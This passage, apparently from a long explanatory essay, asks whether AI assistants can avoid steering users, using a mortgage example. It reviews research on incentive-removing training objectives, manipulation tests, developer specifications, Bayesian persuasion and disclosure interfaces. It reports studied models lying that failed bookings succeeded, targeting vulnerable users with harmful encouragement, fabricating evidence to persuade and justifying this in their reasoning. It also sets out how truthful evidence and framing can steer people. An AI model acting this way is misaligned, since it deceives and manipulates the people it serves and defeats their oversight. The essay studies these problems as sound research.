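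Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and changed the score that decided which recommenders to copy. They tried three defaults for those preferences: the ones users started with, the ones they would have developed under random recommendations, and the ones produced by a simple rule that slightly strengthened each user's preference for their favourite topic. All three reduced the drift in preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy. The random-recommendation default did slightly better than the other two.

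Preferences still drifted under every version, and even when all recommendations were random, because users came to like whatever they saw. Accurate recommendations made the drift worse by showing people the same topics again and again. A recommender can therefore change people's preferences even when it gains nothing from the change.

The method therefore protects people only if their preferences are *stable*, which Farquhar and colleagues define as being unlikely to change for the worse as a side effect. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but withstands careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people are influenced from many directions, but that may not be true of people who rely on one assistant.

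Side effects may also be systematic. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content happens to be radicalising. A recommender that selects content only for how interesting it is will then push that user steadily in one direction. They connect this to Armstrong and Gorman's 2021 point that a system can systematically influence a variable it has no incentive to control if that variable is statistically related to its reward.

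### What this means for a mortgage

Suppose the assistant earns 7 points for clarity when it presents the loans side by side and 6 when it puts the risk or the price first, plus 10 points whenever the principal takes the variable loan. With the chances from earlier, it averages 9 points for risk-first, 12 for side-by-side and 13 for price-first, so it puts the price first. If its developers treat the principal's decision as delicate, every presentation gets the same number of points for the loan, whatever default they pick. The totals then differ only in the points for clarity, so the assistant shows the loans side by side.

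This is an improvement because the commission no longer affects the answer. But the result is close to effect-blind presentation, so the principal's odds now depend on how someone wrote the clarity score. If the side-by-side version weren't available, risk-first and price-first would score equally under the objective. Some accident of training would then determine which one the assistant used, perhaps the same one for every principal, and always putting the price first sways as many people as a commission does.

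The default matters more when the reward depends on the presentation and the decision together. Suppose the principal rates the answer after choosing a loan. They give it 8 if it opened with the main reason for the loan they chose (low price for the variable loan, risk for the fixed one) and 5 if it opened with the other reason.

| Presentation | Average rating in ordinary training | Score if the default is a 30% chance of the variable loan | Score if the default is a 70% chance |
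|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-first | 7.1 | 7.1 | 5.9 |
| Price-first | 7.1 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

Ordinary training scores the two presentations equally, because each tends to produce the decision that makes it look helpful. A path-specific objective breaks the tie in favour of the default presentation. The assistant then gains nothing from changing the principal's mind, but, as with the inaction baseline, it still passes on any influence that was already there.

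Developers would also struggle to calculate these scores for a real conversation. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify path-specific effects that extend over more than one step. Suppose the assistant's first answer prompts the principal to ask about early repayment fees. That question changes what the principal believes and also lets the assistant give a more useful second answer. To score the first answer, developers need to know how the conversation would have gone if the principal had received the better answer but still had the beliefs of someone who never asked the question, and no experiment can put a person in that position.

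A simulation can score an assistant as if it had not changed the person's mind, because a programmer can set each variable separately. The scores are only as good as the simulated people, who may not respond to a new presentation as real people would. Even a poor estimate of what the person would have thought without the assistant's influence removes the incentive to change their mind, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on what the assistant does, but it may favour a worse answer. Developers must also draw the diagram correctly, find a way to measure beliefs, and decide which parts of a person count as delicate. If beliefs count as delicate, the assistant gains nothing from teaching unless its reward includes some other benefit of the lesson.

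### Penalising the change itself

Since a system can change people without having any incentive to, a designer might penalize the change. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) tried this in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and clicked, and used it to predict how users' preferences would change under an unreleased recommender. They then compared the predicted changes with "safe shifts", changes they had some reason to trust.

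They used two crude standards of safety: no change from the user's starting preferences, and the change that would happen under random recommendations, as a stand-in for having no recommender. The new objective added up how much the chosen items would appeal to the user with their current preferences, with their starting preferences, and with the preferences they would have had under random recommendations.

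The table shows results for recommenders that the researchers trained and tested on simulated users whose preferences they could observe directly. Higher numbers mean more appealing items.

| Recommender | To the user as they became | To the user as they started | To the user under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans ahead, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Plans ahead, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |
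| One step at a time, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| One step at a time, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |

Without the penalty, the recommender that planned ahead shifted users toward preferences that were easy to satisfy, and its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, a loss of about 30 percent that would matter to a company. The ranking stayed the same when the researchers used their learned model instead of the users' true preferences. However, they had designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded, and it involved no real people.

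A penalty can limit side effects that a path-specific objective does not account for, but it also discourages changes that people would welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept that their list of safe shifts is incomplete, so the penalty will block some harmless recommenders. The penalty is also hard to apply to an assistant, because a recommender can make random recommendations, but a random answer to a question about mortgages is useless.

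Another proposal concerns systems that learn their goals as they operate. An assistant might ask whether the principal cares more about a low price or steady payments, then earn reward according to the answer. It could gain by wording the question to get whichever answer is easier to satisfy. Farquhar and colleagues write that Armstrong, Leike, Orseau and Legg proposed in 2020 that a system's actions should not influence this learning process, an approach called *uninfluenceable* reward learning. One way to achieve it is to base the reward on what would have happened if the system had not acted.

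For the mortgage assistant, that means serving the preference the borrower would have stated without its help. This works if the borrower wrote down beforehand that they wanted steady payments. If they had never thought about it, there may be no such preference, and the assistant would have to act on the one it helped form or guess at one they never had.

### What language models learn from user feedback

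Training language models on users' reactions can also give them the incentive that these designs address. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always failed. Users disliked hearing about errors, so it learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who wanted approval for them.

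The model also learned which users to influence. When only 2 percent of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement, it identified them from descriptions of their character and behaved properly with everyone else. Tests for sycophancy and toxicity barely detected the change. Williams and colleagues also used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the lying, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This comes close to steering by framing, since a remark about the weather may be true.

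Training also affected the model's explanations. When it reasoned in writing before answering, it nearly always justified harmful encouragement as being good for the user. Christiano's idea of asking an assistant what it is trying to achieve is less reassuring if the training that produces the influence also produces sincere-sounding excuses for it.

Later work shows that the result depends on the setting. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, trained 11 models in three versions of these environments, where half of the users were easy to exploit. When the model played a life coach, larger models exploited those users less (a rank correlation of −0.84 with size). When it gave general advice or answered political questions, larger models exploited them more (0.81 and 0.72). The largest model had 14 billion parameters and most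 of the models were old, so the trend may not extend to current systems. Some models earned high ratings with safe answers, which shows that exploitation isn't inevitable.

The training method may matter too. Eshuijs and colleagues compared a few answers to each prompt, so training mostly reinforced the answers the model already tended to give. Williams and colleagues selected the best and worst conversations from a large pool, so a rare manipulative answer could have a large effect.

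All of these users were simulated. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) reports a test on real users, in which developers trained a chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions.

Such reactions rose by 9.7 percent with moderate training and by 28 percent with stronger training, with the largest increases in role-play, companionship and relationship advice. The strongly trained version also began ending conversations unnecessarily. The test shows that this kind of training works on real people. It doesn't show that the training manipulates them, because it counted reactions and didn't measure whether anyone changed their mind.

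The incentive to change a person's mind is strongest when an assistant is rewarded directly for doing so. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models act as prosecutors in cases from the Old Bailey, London's historic criminal court. Another model played a juror, and the prosecutor earned reward for raising the juror's belief in guilt. With a sceptical juror, training increased the average shift in belief, on a scale from 0 to 1, from 0.49 to 0.86 for one model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for another. Invented claims rose from about one per case to more than six.

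Logical arguments were also associated with larger shifts in belief, but the reward did not distinguish them from fabrications. Wei and colleagues got the best balance by combining instructions about acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and penalties for dishonest tactics. This makes the prosecutor lie less, but it still gains from every change of mind, so its incentive to choose which true evidence to present first is unchanged.

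Feedback can also teach a model to agree with people instead of changing their minds. Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026), in *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, trained copies of the same models on simulated feedback that came mostly from Democrats or mostly from Republicans. The copies then gave different answers to 12 to 41 percent of new questions on which the parties disagree, and on average each leaned towards the party that gave most of its feedback. Such a model gains from leaving people's opinions alone, which isn't neutral either if an honest answer would have changed them.

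### Attempts to remove the incentive from language models

The path-specific experiments used small simulations, but some training methods for language models cut part of the path from a person's mind to the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) find that, roughly, training on human preferences makes a model agree with users more if its agreeing answers already earn a higher average reward than its other answers. They derive the smallest penalty on agreement that prevents this increase, but the penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model had before the training.

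Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) apply the path test to language-model agents in *MONA*. Their method trains an agent only on the reward for its current step, to which an overseer adds points for actions that seem likely to be useful later. They prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or rewards. A mortgage assistant trained with this method would gain nothing from flattering the principal today to get a better rating next week.

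The assistant would still gain from flattering the person to get a better rating today, and Farquhar and colleagues say the method can't fix sycophancy within a single answer. The method also leaves an incentive to sway the overseer. Removing an incentive from one stage of training doesn't guarantee that the assistant has no motive from elsewhere. If its other training has taught it to think fixed loans are wiser, it may put the risk first even though nothing rewards it for doing so.

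*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) intervenes at the level of single answers. People usually rate advice before they know how it turned out, so an assistant can earn a high rating by raising their hopes. In a simulated shop, ordinary training on immediate ratings raised customers' satisfaction while the real value of their purchases fell below zero. One model told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the options had 8K screens, when none did.

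Liang and colleagues instead simulated what happened after the purchase and showed the result to the evaluator before asking for a rating. The simulation didn't depend on what the assistant had said about the product, so false promises no longer raised the rating. Satisfaction and real value then rose together, and the model's answer disclosed that no option had an 8K screen. People in an online study also did better with the retrained assistant.

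This removes the gain from false expectations, but the assistant still gains from steering customers towards purchases they will rate highly. That is harmless in the shop, where each customer has a fixed requirement and the best purchase is the cheapest one that meets it. A principal choosing a mortgage may have no such requirement. They might be equally content with the variable loan after the price-first presentation and the fixed loan after the risk-first one. Both presentations would then earn the same rating in hindsight, and the assistant would still have to show one of them.

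## Can rules about legitimate persuasion replace neutrality?

Developers could restrict how an assistant influences its principal instead of looking for a presentation that has no influence. The assistant could change the principal's mind by giving them reasons to weigh, but not by tricking, pressuring or distracting them.

Developers can apply such a rule only if they can tell manipulation from legitimate persuasion, and philosophers draw that line in different places.

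### Tests for manipulation

According to the philosopher Robert Noggle, manipulation puts someone into a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or attention to the wrong thing. This covers lies, guilt trips and distractions. But applying it to the mortgage requires knowing how much attention a low starting price deserves, which is part of what the principal is trying to decide. Noggle's 1996 version of the view avoids this difficulty by using the influencer's own standard, so an assistant manipulates the principal if it tries to make them care more about the price than it thinks they should. On that version, however, an assistant that sincerely overrates low prices can stress them heavily without manipulating the principal.

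Other philosophers define manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal messages are the clearest case. Lies fit this definition less well, because the victim may reason perfectly well from a false premise. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use a broader definition. They count an influence as manipulative if it deliberately circumvents or weakens someone's capacity to reason, including by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They contrast this with rational persuasion, where the goal is open and the evidence stands up to scrutiny. They treat nudging separately, because a nudge changes the choice architecture. Framing is therefore hard to classify, since opening with a low price may both change the choice architecture and exploit a bias.

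A more practical test is whether the influencer would be willing to disclose the influence. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein apply a version of this test, taken from John Rawls, to governments. An assistant can apply it without knowing how much attention the price deserves. But if the assistant predicts that disclosure won't change the principal's decision, it has little reason to hide its influence.

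| What the assistant does | Does it create a faulty mental state? | Does it bypass reason? | Would the assistant want to hide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says falsely that interest rates can't rise | Yes | Only on a broad definition | Yes |
| Opens with a true but frightening story about a family | Only if the fear is out of proportion | Arguably | Probably not |
| Puts the price first to earn a commission | Only if the principal then gives the price too much weight | Probably not | Probably |
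| Puts the price first because the principal asked about it | Probably not | No | No |

### Looking at the mechanism

El-Sayed and colleagues tried to make such definitions usable in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024). They distinguish harm caused by the outcome of persuasion, such as a bad investment, from harm caused by the process. On their account, manipulation harms people's autonomy even when it fails. They argue that most safeguards focus on outcomes, and they propose examining the mechanisms a system uses to persuade. These include building rapport, seeming human, personalising messages, deceiving people and altering the setting in which people choose.

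A practical advantage of this approach is that developers can look for a mechanism in a model's answers before release. Under a rule that depends on significant harm, such as the EU's ban, they have to predict what will happen to people afterwards.

Akbulut and colleagues turned part of this work into a list of eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning other people or groups
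- making someone doubt their surroundings
- making someone doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

The price-first mortgage presentation contains none of these, but a strict judge might count the risk-first presentation as an appeal to fear, because it opens with how far the payments could rise. A rule against such appeals would restrict only the means of persuasion, yet it could tilt advice towards the variable-rate loan, since much of the case against that loan is a warning.

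### What developers require

Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publish documents describing how they want their models to behave. *Claude’s Constitution* generally prefers good values and judgment to strict rules, and accepts that judgment comes "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". Anthropic also says Claude may not always live up to the document.

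Under the text that Anthropic published in January 2026, Claude must not create a false impression through technically true statements, deceptive framing or selective emphasis. It may try to change people's minds with evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments, and it may appeal to emotion only where the appeal is accurate and relevant. It should offer balanced perspectives where relevant and be wary of promoting its own views. If Claude would not be comfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, the document treats that as a sign that something has gone wrong.

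Claude may still choose its emphasis out of compassion. The constitution's example is someone whose pet has died of a preventable illness and who asks if they could have done something differently. Claude shouldn't claim that nothing could have helped, but it can point out that hindsight makes things look clearer than they were. This seems humane and honest, but Claude would also be choosing this framing for its effect on the owner's feelings, which may affect whether they get another pet.

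OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists its core values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

In the new text, OpenAI also wants its model to consider how a user might respond to relevant information or more time to think (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). For example, the model can point out that a user may regret sending an angry email. But it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

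This protects the principal from an assistant that skips the question and arranges the loan it expects them to want. It doesn't require the assistant to ignore its forecasts when deciding what to say. If the assistant mentions the risk because it predicts that the principal will regret the variable loan, it is supporting reflection, as OpenAI asks, but it is also choosing a presentation because of a predicted reaction.

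Earlier versions of the Spec dealt with emphasis more directly. OpenAI introduced one with a promise to avoid "steering users with an agenda", and that version's text counted selective emphasis and omitting viewpoints as possible forms of steering. In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI also committed to not letting anyone use its models for manipulation.

For Anthropic, emphasis is wrong mainly when it leaves a false impression, while under OpenAI's earlier wording, it was wrong when it served an agenda. An assistant that puts the price first to earn a commission has an agenda, but the principal may end up with no false beliefs about either loan. If an assistant has no agenda and leaves no false impression, it meets both standards whether it shows the price first or sets the loans side by side.

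Publishing a rule doesn't ensure that models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84 percent on average against Anthropic's constitution at the time. GPT-4.1 scored 79 percent against OpenAI's rules, but did worse on avoiding political manipulation. Both companies have since replaced these models and revised the documents.

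### Do manipulative means change more minds?

Banning manipulative methods reduces steering only if those methods cause much of it. Akbulut and colleagues tested this with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies of 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

The studies covered public policy, finance and health. In the finance studies, participants divided an imaginary sum, such as $1,000, between a steady fund and a riskier one. In the health studies, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective and the other less likely to cause side effects. In every study, participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the subject, and rated it again. They could then act on their opinion, for instance by signing a petition or investing part of a bonus.

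About a third of the participants read cards that argued for one side. The rest talked to the model for at least five turns each way, and the researchers gave the model a hidden goal in all of these conversations. For half of this group, they also told the model to use manipulative cues. For the other half, they didn't mention the cues and told it not to deceive anyone or invent information.

Akbulut and colleagues measured process and outcome separately. Another language model counted the cues in the conversations about policy. At least one cue appeared in 30.3 percent of the model's answers when it was instructed to use them, and in 8.8 percent when it wasn't. The outcome measures recorded only whether people's opinions or actions moved towards the hidden goal.

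| Subject | Talking to the model, compared with reading cards | Telling the model to use manipulative cues |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | More people changed or strengthened their view, or would sign a petition | No clear difference |
| Finance | More people changed or strengthened their view, or invested their bonus | More people strengthened their view, but otherwise no clear difference |
| Health | Without the instruction to use cues, fewer people strengthened their view | More people changed their view |

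In public policy, the model therefore used far fewer cues without becoming clearly less persuasive, though the tests could have missed a small difference. This supports Armstrong's objection that a ban on bad methods achieves little if pleasant ones work just as well. So does a large study by Hackenburg and colleagues, cited by Akbulut and colleagues, in which the amount of factual information in a model's answers mattered more than personalisation or the model's size.

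People were less likely to move towards the model's goal in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and they changed more in conversations where it maligned others or cast doubt on their surroundings. These are only correlations, and the model may have tried fear and guilt mostly on people who were already resisting.

The results don't show that honest persuasion is generally as strong as manipulation. Even the model that wasn't told to use cues still used some, and it had a hidden goal, which openness about goals would rule out. The cards were also one-sided, so the study compared two ways of steering people. Results varied by country too, with India differing from Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons.

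### Truthful evidence can steer a rational person

Even if we removed every lie, bias and manipulative cue, someone who chooses what evidence a person sees could still steer them. The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow showed this in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge.

Of every 100 defendants, 30 are guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, but must choose an investigation in advance, tell the judge how it works and report the result truthfully.

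With no investigation, the judge convicts nobody, because each defendant has only a 30 percent chance of being guilty. A perfect investigation leads to 30 convictions. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also incriminates each innocent one with probability *x*. After an incriminating result, the chance of guilt is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

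The probability that an incriminated defendant is guilty is at least one half as long as *x*, the share of innocent defendants who are incriminated, is no more than 3/7. At *x* = 3/7, the investigation incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows that half of these 60 are innocent but convicts them all, because a probability of one half is just enough to convict.

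Sixty is the most convictions the prosecutor can get, because only 30 people are guilty and at least half of those convicted must be guilty for the judge to agree.

The judge makes no mistake in reasoning. Their estimates are also right on average, since 60 defendants with a 50 percent chance of guilt and 40 with no chance average out to the original 30 percent. But the investigation doesn't help the judge. Without it, the judge would acquit everyone and be right in 70 cases. After the investigation, the judge is still right in 70 cases, correctly convicting 30 people and acquitting 40.

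An assistant that earns a commission on variable loans could do the same. Suppose such a loan suits 30 in 100 borrowers, and borrowers take it if it has at least an even chance of suiting them. The assistant runs a suitability check that approves those 30 and 30 of the other 70. It reports each result truthfully and publishes the error rate. All 60 approved borrowers take the loan, because it has an even chance of suiting each of them, and it doesn't suit half of them.

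This assistant is not manipulative by any of the tests. The borrowers reach accurate beliefs by reasoning, and the assistant discloses how the check works. It could even admit to the commission. A perfectly rational borrower has already allowed for the errors, so learning why the assistant chose the check wouldn't change their estimate.

We can see the problem by asking what the assistant would have done without the commission. It would have had no reason to choose a check with so many errors. The fault lies in why it chose the evidence, and rules about means don't cover that.

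### Adding framing to the model

In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, wording has no effect. Dütting, Hossain and colleagues point out in *Framing and Signaling* that, under this model, a shoe advertisement would work equally well with the slogan "Wear Nike" or "Just Do It", as long as it carried the same information. The later version of their paper adds the effects of wording to the model.

In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) assume that a framing *c* gives the listener an initial belief *μ<sub>c</sub>*. The listener then receives a signal, such as the result of an investigation, and updates that belief rationally. A persuader can therefore choose the framing, the rule that produces the signals, or both.

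Their courtroom example shows how much a small change of framing can matter. The true chance of guilt is 33 percent. The prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones. (The paper's wording reverses the two cases, but its figures fit only this version.) If the judge starts from 33 percent, a recommendation to convict raises the chance of guilt to about 49.6 percent, and the judge acquits. If the framing raises the starting belief to one third, the same recommendation raises it to exactly 50 percent, and the judge convicts, so the conviction rate rises from zero to about 66 percent.

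The jump is this large because every case sits just below the judge's threshold. If judges' thresholds were spread evenly between 40 and 60 percent, the same framing would change the verdicts of only about 2 judges in 100. Small changes of wording therefore have the most effect when someone is nearly undecided, or when a persuader can find the people who are.

Dütting and colleagues also prove that finding the best framing for a fixed signalling rule is computationally hard, even for a persuader who knows what belief each framing produces. No known method solves every such problem quickly. But this offers people little protection, because the best combination of framing and signal is easy to find when the persuader can produce any belief through framing and cares only about what the listener does. The persuader chooses a framing that makes the listener want to take the action the persuader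 prefers, then sends a signal that conveys no information.

To try this in practice, Dütting and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write and repeatedly improve descriptions of an imaginary estate agent, Jeremy, for two imaginary buyers. The model also estimated what each buyer would believe about the homes Jeremy might show them, and checked the descriptions for accuracy. For Henry, who loves the outdoors, the best description mentioned hiking and presented Jeremy's building experience as useful for finding low-maintenance homes. For Lilly, who has children and a dog, it mentioned Jeremy's dog and presented the same experience as useful for finding spacious homes. Jeremy's score, which measured how well the buyers' predicted choices served him, rose from 0.30 to 0.40 for Henry, out of a possible 0.41, and from 0.33 to 0.42 for Lilly, out of a possible 0.46.

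Fifty Americans then estimated what the buyers would believe. Their answers shifted in the same direction as the model's, but by less and with more variation. This only partly supports the forecasts, because the participants were guessing about someone else and no real house purchases were involved.

The accuracy check was also lenient. Henry read that Jeremy specialised in homes for outdoor enthusiasts, and Lilly read that he had spent eight years helping families find homes in the suburbs. Nothing in Jeremy's profile supports either claim. A stricter check could have removed both. But Jeremy's hobbies and his dog are real, so no accuracy check would stop the model from mentioning each to the buyer who cares about it.

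### Completeness, questions and opposing advisers

One reply is to add a duty of completeness, so that the persuader can't gain by leaving things out. In the courtroom example, a duty to report every result isn't enough, because the prosecutor already reports them all and gains by choosing which investigation to run. A duty to run the most informative investigation available would reduce convictions from 60 to 30.

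An assistant that searches the web or runs calculations for the principal can also steer them by choosing where to look, even if it reports everything it finds. A duty to look for whatever would help the principal most is therefore better than a duty to reveal everything, but it requires a judgment about what helps. That duty also doesn't determine the order of presentation, since all three mortgage presentations are equally complete.

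A duty of balance would have ruled out the model's one-sided arguments in the Google DeepMind studies. That could matter a great deal, since those arguments shifted people's opinions while using few manipulative cues. The duty constrains an assistant less when many presentations would count as balanced.

The principal can also ask questions. A judge who learned that half of the incriminated defendants were innocent would ask for a further test. This works if the principal knows what is missing, but their questions depend partly on what they have just read. In the DeepMind studies, people could challenge the model over at least five turns of conversation, which also gave the model more chances to persuade them. In policy and finance, it still influenced them more than static cards did.

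An opposing adviser can ask questions that the principal wouldn't think of. Suppose a defence lawyer can order a further truthful test on the 60 incriminated defendants, and it proves that just one is guilty. The judge convicts that person but acquits the other 59, because only 29 of them, slightly less than half, are guilty, so convictions fall from 60 to 1.

A prosecutor who expects this does best to choose a perfect investigation from the start. That secures 30 convictions, and no further test can undo them. The judge then reaches the right verdict every time, although neither lawyer was trying to help the judge do so.

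For an assistant, this suggests giving the principal a second system to argue for the other loan. It would protect them well against selective evidence if it could do its own research. It would be less reliable against framing, because the better-written argument may win, and someone still has to decide which adviser speaks first. Two advisers built on the same model may also overlook the same things. If one loan is plainly better, a skilled adviser arguing for the other could make the choice look closer than it is.

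### Does disclosure weaken the influence?

The remaining safeguard is to tell people about the influence. Experiments with defaults mostly suggest that disclosure doesn't weaken their effect, although it should if Bovens is right that many nudges work better unnoticed.

In a 2015 study by George Loewenstein and colleagues, participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a form for recording how doctors should treat someone who has become too ill to decide. The form had preselected answers. The researchers told some participants about these defaults before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The defaults still influenced both groups.

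In 2018, Hendrik Bruns and colleagues tested a default that encouraged people to give money to climate protection. They told some participants that the default might influence them, others what its purpose was, and others both. The default raised contributions, and none of the disclosures clearly reduced its effect.

These results are a partial answer to the claim that nudges depend on deceit, but they give less support to the idea that disclosure gives people back control. Participants may have kept the default because they didn't mind it, or because knowing about an influence doesn't make it easy to resist. In either case, an assistant could disclose its framing and expect most of the effect to remain.

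Disclosure had a much larger effect when people learned that an AI system was working against them. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), 488 Americans asked an AI agent for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The agent had a hidden, harmful aim, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the others used DISARM, an interface that exposed the agent's tactics and hidden incentives.

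After the agent's third reply, DISARM showed these participants a warning that the agent could be manipulative. From then on, it put a label under each manipulative reply. Participants could open the reply to see the relevant phrase, how the tactic might work on them and whose interest it might serve. Their beliefs moved 78 percent less towards the agent's aim than those of people without the interface. They also thought the advice was more biased and the agent less ethical.

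The disclosed purpose may explain the contrast with the default experiments. People may be happy to go along with a default when they learn that it is meant to protect the climate, but they have good reason to resist an adviser when they learn that the adviser wants them to take bad risks. DISARM also differed from the default experiments by giving people repeated warnings and a short tutorial, and by calling the tactics manipulative, which is itself a strong framing.

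Smith and colleagues gave both groups the same manipulative agent, so their experiment can't show whether DISARM helps people tell bad advice from good. A warning that made people distrust everything the agent wrote could also have reduced its influence. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers would need to test the DISARM interface with an honest agent too and see whether people still took its good advice.

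DISARM also had information that an ordinary user would lack. The agent chose its tactic and incentive before writing each reply, and the interface displayed that choice. Smith and colleagues also tried to identify tactics from the text alone. Two of them labelled 100 replies and agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.35 to 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). A language model's labels matched theirs little more than chance would predict (0.01 to 0.11). Outsiders would find it even harder to enforce rules about the order of accurate facts, because an answer that puts price first reads the same whatever the assistant's reason for it.

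## Can people choose how their options are presented?

The principal could also decide how options are presented, for example by telling the assistant to open every comparison with the worst case or to describe all loans under the same headings. This is a *meta-choice*, a choice about how one's later choices will be presented. The assistant may still foresee the effect of the presentation, but it no longer picks the presentation.

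### Kinds of control

| Arrangement | What the person controls | What they leave to others |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instruction | The form of later answers | How the assistant applies it to cases they never thought of |
| Self-nudge | Parts of their own surroundings, such as notifications | Everything they haven't arranged |
| Required active choice | Which option they take, with no default to fall into | Whether they have to choose, and how the options look |
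| Delegation | Who decides | The decision itself |

Reijula and Hertwig (2020), in *Self-Nudging and the Citizen Choice Architect*, propose that people learn how nudges work and use them on themselves. Someone who eats too much chocolate spread can keep it in the fridge, where it gets too hard to spread right away. Someone who keeps checking social media can make a news site their browser's home page. People can also reframe a choice. A runner who wants to stay in bed on a wet morning can ask whether they want to be someone who runs only in perfect weather.

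Reijula and Hertwig argue that self-nudging avoids the usual worries about autonomy, because no outside party arranges the setting and each person decides how hard their self-nudge will be to undo. They acknowledge that nobody had tested their examples and that how to design effective self-nudges is largely an open question.

The argument for self-nudging is weaker when an assistant does the nudging. A person who moves a jar to the fridge can see what they have done, but someone who asks an assistant to put more emphasis on long-term costs relies on it to do so, and may have learned from the same assistant that this would help.

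Requiring people to make an active choice gives them less control than it seems to. Sunstein (2014), in *Choosing Not to Choose*, points out that many people would rather leave decisions about health or pensions to an institution they trust. Forcing them to choose overrides that wish, so it can also be paternalistic. Sunstein thinks the right arrangement depends largely on how much effort the decision takes and how serious mistakes would be.

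In a second article, *Active Choosing or Default Rules?*, Sunstein (2014) favours a default where the subject is complex and unfamiliar, and sees a better case for active choice where people understand the subject and their situations differ. These criteria conflict for mortgages, because most people are unfamiliar with them but have different situations. A default fitted to the individual could resolve this. According to The Regulatory Review's *Active Choosing versus Default Rules*, Sunstein told a seminar that such defaults may be right if whoever sets them is informed, capable and trustworthy.

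But many people don't want to delegate everything. When Sunstein asked about "predictive shopping", which relies on data about people's previous choices, most preferred to choose for themselves. If a person does let the assistant pick the loan, it defers to their wish to delegate but uses its own judgment about the loan.

### The regress

To choose a presentation, the principal has to hear which ones are available. The assistant could ask whether they want to start with the price or the risk, or whether they want to start with the basics or the worst that could happen. If it can predict which presentation they would choose in response to each question, and which loan they would choose after each presentation, it can steer them by choosing the question. Letting the principal choose the question raises the same problem, because the assistant would have to choose how to present the questions.

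Economists and philosophers have studied a similar regress in ordinary decisions. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, gives the example of someone deciding how much to save for retirement. They could pick a sum, choose a method for picking one, or first think about which method to choose. Each step up seems to improve the decision for the same reason as the last, so it is unclear where to stop. The philosopher Holly Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asks whether there is a regress problem at all.

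*How to Decide How to Decide How to* (Lipman, 1991) gives the problem a mathematical form. Imagine someone choosing between a certain $100 and a bet that pays $200 unless a particular 500-digit number is prime. They could take either option, try to work out whether the number is prime, or buy a book of algorithms first. Each added option brings new uncertainty, such as whether their calculator can handle a number that long, and therefore new ways of reducing it.

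Let *U*(*O*) be the person's uncertainty about a set of options *O*, and let *D* give the options they have in the face of that uncertainty, including ways to reduce it. The regress ends at a fixed point, a set for which

*O* = *D*(*U*(*O*)).

At that point, another round adds nothing. Lipman shows that, without further assumptions, going up one level for every whole number may never reach such a set. But the process always reaches one if it continues far enough beyond the finite levels, into what mathematicians call transfinite levels. Lipman uses these levels to show that a complete description of the person's options exists, and nobody has to think through the levels themselves. Lipman then assumes that the person takes whichever option looks best.

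Lipman answers a different question from the principal's, because Lipman takes the person's perception of the options as given. The assistant can change that perception at every level, so even with a complete list of meta-choices, it could still influence how the principal sees them.

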